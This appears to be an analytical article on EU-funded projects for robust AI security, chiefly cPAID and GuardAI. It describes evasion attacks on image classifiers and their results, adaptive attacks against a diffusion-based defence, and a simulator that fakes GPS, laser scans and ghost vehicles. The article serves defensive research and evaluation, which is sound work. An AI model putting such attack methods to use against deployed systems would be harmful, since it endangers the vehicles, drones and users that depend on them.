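German and Spanish organisations together requested 35% of the money in the winning projects. Success rates varied widely between countries. Polish organisations won 10 of the 26 places they applied for and Czech ones 9 of 20, while French organisations won 8 of 170 and Swedish ones none of 36. With only 12 projects, a single large consortium can change a country's result, so these figures are weak evidence of which nationalities make the best partners.

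The winning proposals requested €67.3 million in total, about €6.9 million more than the call's budget of €60.4 million. The ECCC doesn't explain the gap. Organisations from associated countries requested almost exactly that amount, and since those countries pay into Horizon Europe, their contributions may have covered the difference. The match could also be a coincidence. The ECCC may instead have reduced some of the grants before signing them.

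## What the funded projects do and how to judge them

Only the 2023 topic, "Security of robust AI systems", has projects old enough to have published much. Two of them, cPAID and GuardAI, started on 1 October 2024 and run until the end of September 2027. cPAID is building a general defence framework for AI applications, while GuardAI protects models that run on drones, connected vehicles and network equipment.

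### cPAID: a framework for protecting AI applications

The partners call cPAID "platform-agnostic", meaning it should work with any software or cloud provider. *Cloud-based, Platform-agnostic adversarial AI Defence framework*, from the CDSL research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, lists the project under HORIZON-CL3-2023-CS-01-03, the 2023 AI topic. The budget is €5,514,912.50, and the EU contribution should be close to that because the topic covered up to 100% of costs.

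Uni Systems Luxembourg coordinates the project, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 17 other participants. The 18 organisations come from 13 countries, and eight are small or medium-sized companies. An equal split of the funding would give each organisation about €306,000 over three years. VUB, which handles ethics, receives €260,500.

The partners plan to counter both poisoning and evasion by combining many methods, including adversarial training, feature reduction (removing inputs that a model doesn't need and an attacker could exploit), explainable AI and threat intelligence. They also want to write guidelines that could lead to certification schemes. That is a lot of work for €5.5 million. Using more defences doesn't necessarily make a system safer, so the partners will need to show that the combination stops attacks that adversarial training alone would miss.

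According to VUB's *Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial aI Defence framework*, the consortium will test the framework in five real-world scenarios and judge each from a technical, economic and social perspective. VUB's example of an AI system at risk is an autonomous ship that uses sensors to adjust its movements. Irish Tech News reported that the consortium includes a hospital.

### cPAID's experiment on image classifiers

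In a cPAID experiment, Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, attacked five image classifiers with four evasion methods. They built a tool, EVAISION, to run the attacks, and repeated each one five times. The attacker had full access to the model in each case:

- FGSM changes the whole image in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error.
- PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind.
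- DeepFool looks for the shortest route to a wrong answer.
- Carlini & Wagner (C&W) searches for a very small change that still fools the model.

The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The figures after each attack are the original accuracy minus the reported drop.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
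|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 87 | 33 | 63 | 11 | 55 |
| LeNet | 82 | 39 | 57 | 10 | 54 |
| Simple CNN | 89 | 25 | 44 | 6 | 11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84 | 19 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| VGG11 | 87 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 74 |

A buyer should judge a model by its worst result rather than its average. Every model's accuracy fell to 11% or below under at least one attack, and random guessing would score 10%. VGG11, for example, looks fairly safe when tested only with C&W, but DeepFool almost completely defeats it.

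The experiment has serious weaknesses. PGD, which takes many small steps, should work at least as well as FGSM, which takes one large step under the same limits. It did less damage to three of the five models, probably because of its settings. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks to each model. MobileNetV2 classified only 18% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly before any attack, although a well-trained version can exceed 90%, so its small drop in accuracy under attack on that dataset is almost useless for judging robustness.

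Zarras et al. also didn't test any defences, so the experiment can't show whether cPAID's framework works. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer questioned the originality of the first version and another noted that it gave no repository for the code. The journal accepted the article after two revisions.

Later work is closer to the project's purpose. The six publications listed in CORDIS's *Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial aI Defence framework* include a 2026 article on adversarial training and real-time detection and a conference paper on attacks that use printed or digital patches to fool object detectors. The article on adversarial training is the best place to start when assessing cPAID's defences.

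### GuardAI: AI on drones, vehicles and networks

GuardAI has ten partners and a coordinator in Nicosia. CORDIS lists it as a Research and Innovation Action from the 2023 call. Its three main aims, resistance to adversarial attacks, awareness of context and security by design, match the outcomes in the AI topic almost exactly. The EU contribution is probably within the €4–6 million range that the Commission expected for each grant.

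*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026), the project's overview, explains why small devices are hard to protect. A drone has little computing power, so engineers compress its models, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. This compression can undo much of the benefit of adversarial training.

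One GuardAI method cleans an image before the model classifies it. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a ship so that the model classifies it as a car. The defender adds random noise, which masks the attacker's small changes. A diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, then restores a clean image of the ship.

The standard version can need hundreds of steps, which is too slow for a drone. The GuardAI team used a variant that skips steps and trained a smaller model to imitate the large one. The result was up to 60 times faster and more than 85% smaller.

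The team then tested it with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. The attacker approximated the parts of the cleaning process that are hard to calculate, and averaged over many rounds of random noise. Under these attacks, accuracy was 55.7% with the standard method and 74.3% with GuardAI's.

This is the strongest result from either project, because the attackers knew about the defence. But more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Savva and colleagues also don't report the dataset, the permitted size of the changes or the accuracy on unaltered images. The shorter process may also make it practical for an attacker to calculate every step exactly instead of approximating, which would be a tougher test of the defence.

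**Knowing when to decline.** Another method helps a model recognise inputs it shouldn't trust. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) starts with models that output an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. A model that reads handwritten digits has ten possible answers, so with 90 units of evidence its uncertainty is 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1.

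An attacker can make such a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. To counter this, Barker and colleagues' method, C-EDL, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each input. If the answers conflict, C-EDL reduces the evidence. Reducing it from 90 units to 10 would raise the uncertainty to 10/20, or 0.5, and the model could decline to answer.

C-EDL reduced the share of adversarial inputs that the model accepted by up to about 90% across several datasets and attacks, with little loss on normal inputs. The typical reduction was smaller. C-EDL also requires a safe fallback for when the model declines an input. This is easier to provide for a drone, which can hover and wait for an operator, than for a car on a motorway.

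Barker and colleagues work at the University of York. British organisations could not receive EU money from the 2023 call, so national funds probably paid for York's part in GuardAI, including one of the project's best-published results.

**Using other sensors.** GuardAI also combines ordinary cameras with infrared ones. In a test on drone images of vehicles, adding infrared raised the detection score from 39.87% to 53.31%. When the team added noise to the images, the scores fell to 16.23% with the ordinary camera alone and 20.89% with both. But the noise was random, whereas a real attacker would choose the most damaging changes. The test therefore shows more about faulty sensors than about security.

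To locate vehicles with unreliable GPS, the partners compare camera views with satellite images. This reduced a position error of 8 metres by more than 66%, but an error of 15 metres by only about 20%. An attacker who can fake GPS signals could choose a large error, which the method corrects less well.

The partners plan to test their tools on drones that monitor infrastructure, on 5G networks and on connected vehicles, including a self-driving Polaris Ranger. They have also built a simulator for testing attacks on vehicles that would be too dangerous to try on a real road. According to *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025), the simulator can add, move or remove points in a laser scan, fake GPS positions and create "ghost" vehicles that exist only in radio messages.

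### Other projects

The 2023 topic may have funded a third project if its budget was large enough. EuroAccess lists €12 million, which would leave at most €2.5 million after cPAID's €5.5 million and a grant of €4–6 million for GuardAI, too little for another grant of the expected size. But the Commission almost certainly raised the budget to €15 million, which would leave €3.5–5.5 million and could cover a third grant. KIOS (2025), the University of Cyprus research centre that takes part in GuardAI, announced a collaboration with cPAID and another Horizon Europe project, CoEvolution. CoEvolution could be the third project, but the budget alone can't confirm that.

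Projects from the 2025 generative AI topic are too new to judge by results, since the ECCC planned to sign the grants in July 2026. Sec4AI4Sec, from the 2022 call, is an older example of Cluster 3 funding for AI in cyber defence. It set out to use AI to help programmers write and test secure code, and to find weaknesses in software that itself contains AI. CORDIS lists Airbus, SAP and Thales among its partners, alongside five universities. The partners planned to test their methods on 5G networks, aviation safety systems and the certification of software from outside suppliers.

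Large companies like these can try new tools on their own products, which makes the tools more likely to be used in practice. But Sec4AI4Sec predates the generative AI topic, so it is a poor guide to what the €12–14 million grants will produce.

### More than four years from call to final result

The call that funded cPAID opened in June 2023, four years and three months before the project ends, and the Commission wrote the topic earlier still.

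| Step | Date | Months since the Commission adopted the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the topic | December 2022 | 0 |
| Call opens | 29 June 2023 | 7 |
| Deadline for proposals | 23 November 2023 | 12 |
| Project starts | 1 October 2024 | 22 |
| PeerJ accepts the EVAISION article | 3 October 2025 | 34 |
| Project ends | 30 September 2027 | 58 |

More than ten months passed between the call deadline and the first day of work, so researchers who had found a promising defence in 2023 would have had to wait or pay for the work themselves. The call dates come from EuroAccess.

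During those 58 months, language models went from a novelty to part of everyday software, and prompt injection became a major threat. A reviewer of the EVAISION article asked for more recent literature on attacks against language models, including prompt injection. The published version discusses these attacks briefly, but its experiment covers only image classifiers.

The delay doesn't explain everything. All four attacks in that experiment date from 2017 or earlier, so the team could have chosen newer ones. Consortia can also update their tools during a project. GuardAI's infrared test used YOLOv10, an object detector that came out in May 2024, six months after the deadline for proposals. But replacing a detector is much easier than moving an 18-partner project from images to AI agents.

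Long projects do have advantages for standards bodies, which need years to agree on how to test a product and need methods that will still make sense when they finish. GuardAI's partners, which include the Cyprus Organisation for Standardisation, plan to propose benchmarks for robust AI, according to KIOS's *New Publication Alert from the GuardAI Project!* (2026). They have also met the chair of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act.

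A three-year grant also gives a university enough time to train researchers and keep a team together. The York team followed C-EDL with another method for recognising unreliable answers, which it presented at a specialist conference in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026).

Long grants therefore suit problems that change slowly. Cars and drones stay in use for years, and researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. A fixed three-year plan is a poor fit for attacks on language models and agents. A consortium could reduce this problem by reserving a work package for attacks that appear after the project starts and describing in advance how it will choose them.

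### Four questions for judging a project

Publication counts and partner lists reveal little about whether a defence works. Four questions are more useful:

1. Did the team test its defence with strong adaptive attacks?
2. Did it release its code and data?
3. Does anyone outside the consortium use the result?
4. Has a standards body adopted any of it?

Tests against adaptive attacks matter most, because real attackers adapt to the defences they face. Released code lets other researchers try to break the defence, including with attacks that appear after the project ends. Use by an outsider is better evidence of demand than use by a partner, because the grant pays partners to take part. A good test that is written into a standard can reach companies that have never heard of the project.

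| Question | cPAID | GuardAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks | Not in the EVAISION experiment, which tested no defences | Yes for image cleaning, but not for the infrared test |
| Code and data | Public data; code release unclear | Partly |
| Outside user | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| Standard | Guidelines planned | Benchmarks planned, with a standards body as partner |

GuardAI has stronger published evidence, mainly because of the image-cleaning test. It is also more open. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe their simulator as open source, and Paper Notes' *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* links to a public repository for C-EDL.

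cPAID could still catch up, since its main product is the complete framework and the EVAISION experiment is only a small part of the work. The five scenarios will be the real test. If the partners let an independent team attack the hospital's system, for example, and publish the failures as well as the successes, the results would be worth more than another comparison of small image classifiers.

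Neither project has yet shown that an outside organisation relies on its tools. That is normal for research with ten months left to run, but outside adoption rarely happens without a plan and a budget. LLM4CIP, a Digital Europe project that uses language models to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for attacks, has both. Its coordinator plans to spend more than half the budget on bringing in up to 42 companies, at up to €60,000 each, according to a sponsored article, Romania Insider's *ASSIST Software Positions Romania at the Center of Europe’s AI Cybersecurity Effort* (2026). Because those companies will also be paid to take part, the number that keep using the tools after the funding ends will be better evidence of reliance than the number that join.

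Applicants for the 2027 call can address the same questions in their proposals. They could assign one partner to try to break the others' defences, set a date for releasing the code and name an outside organisation that has agreed to try the result.
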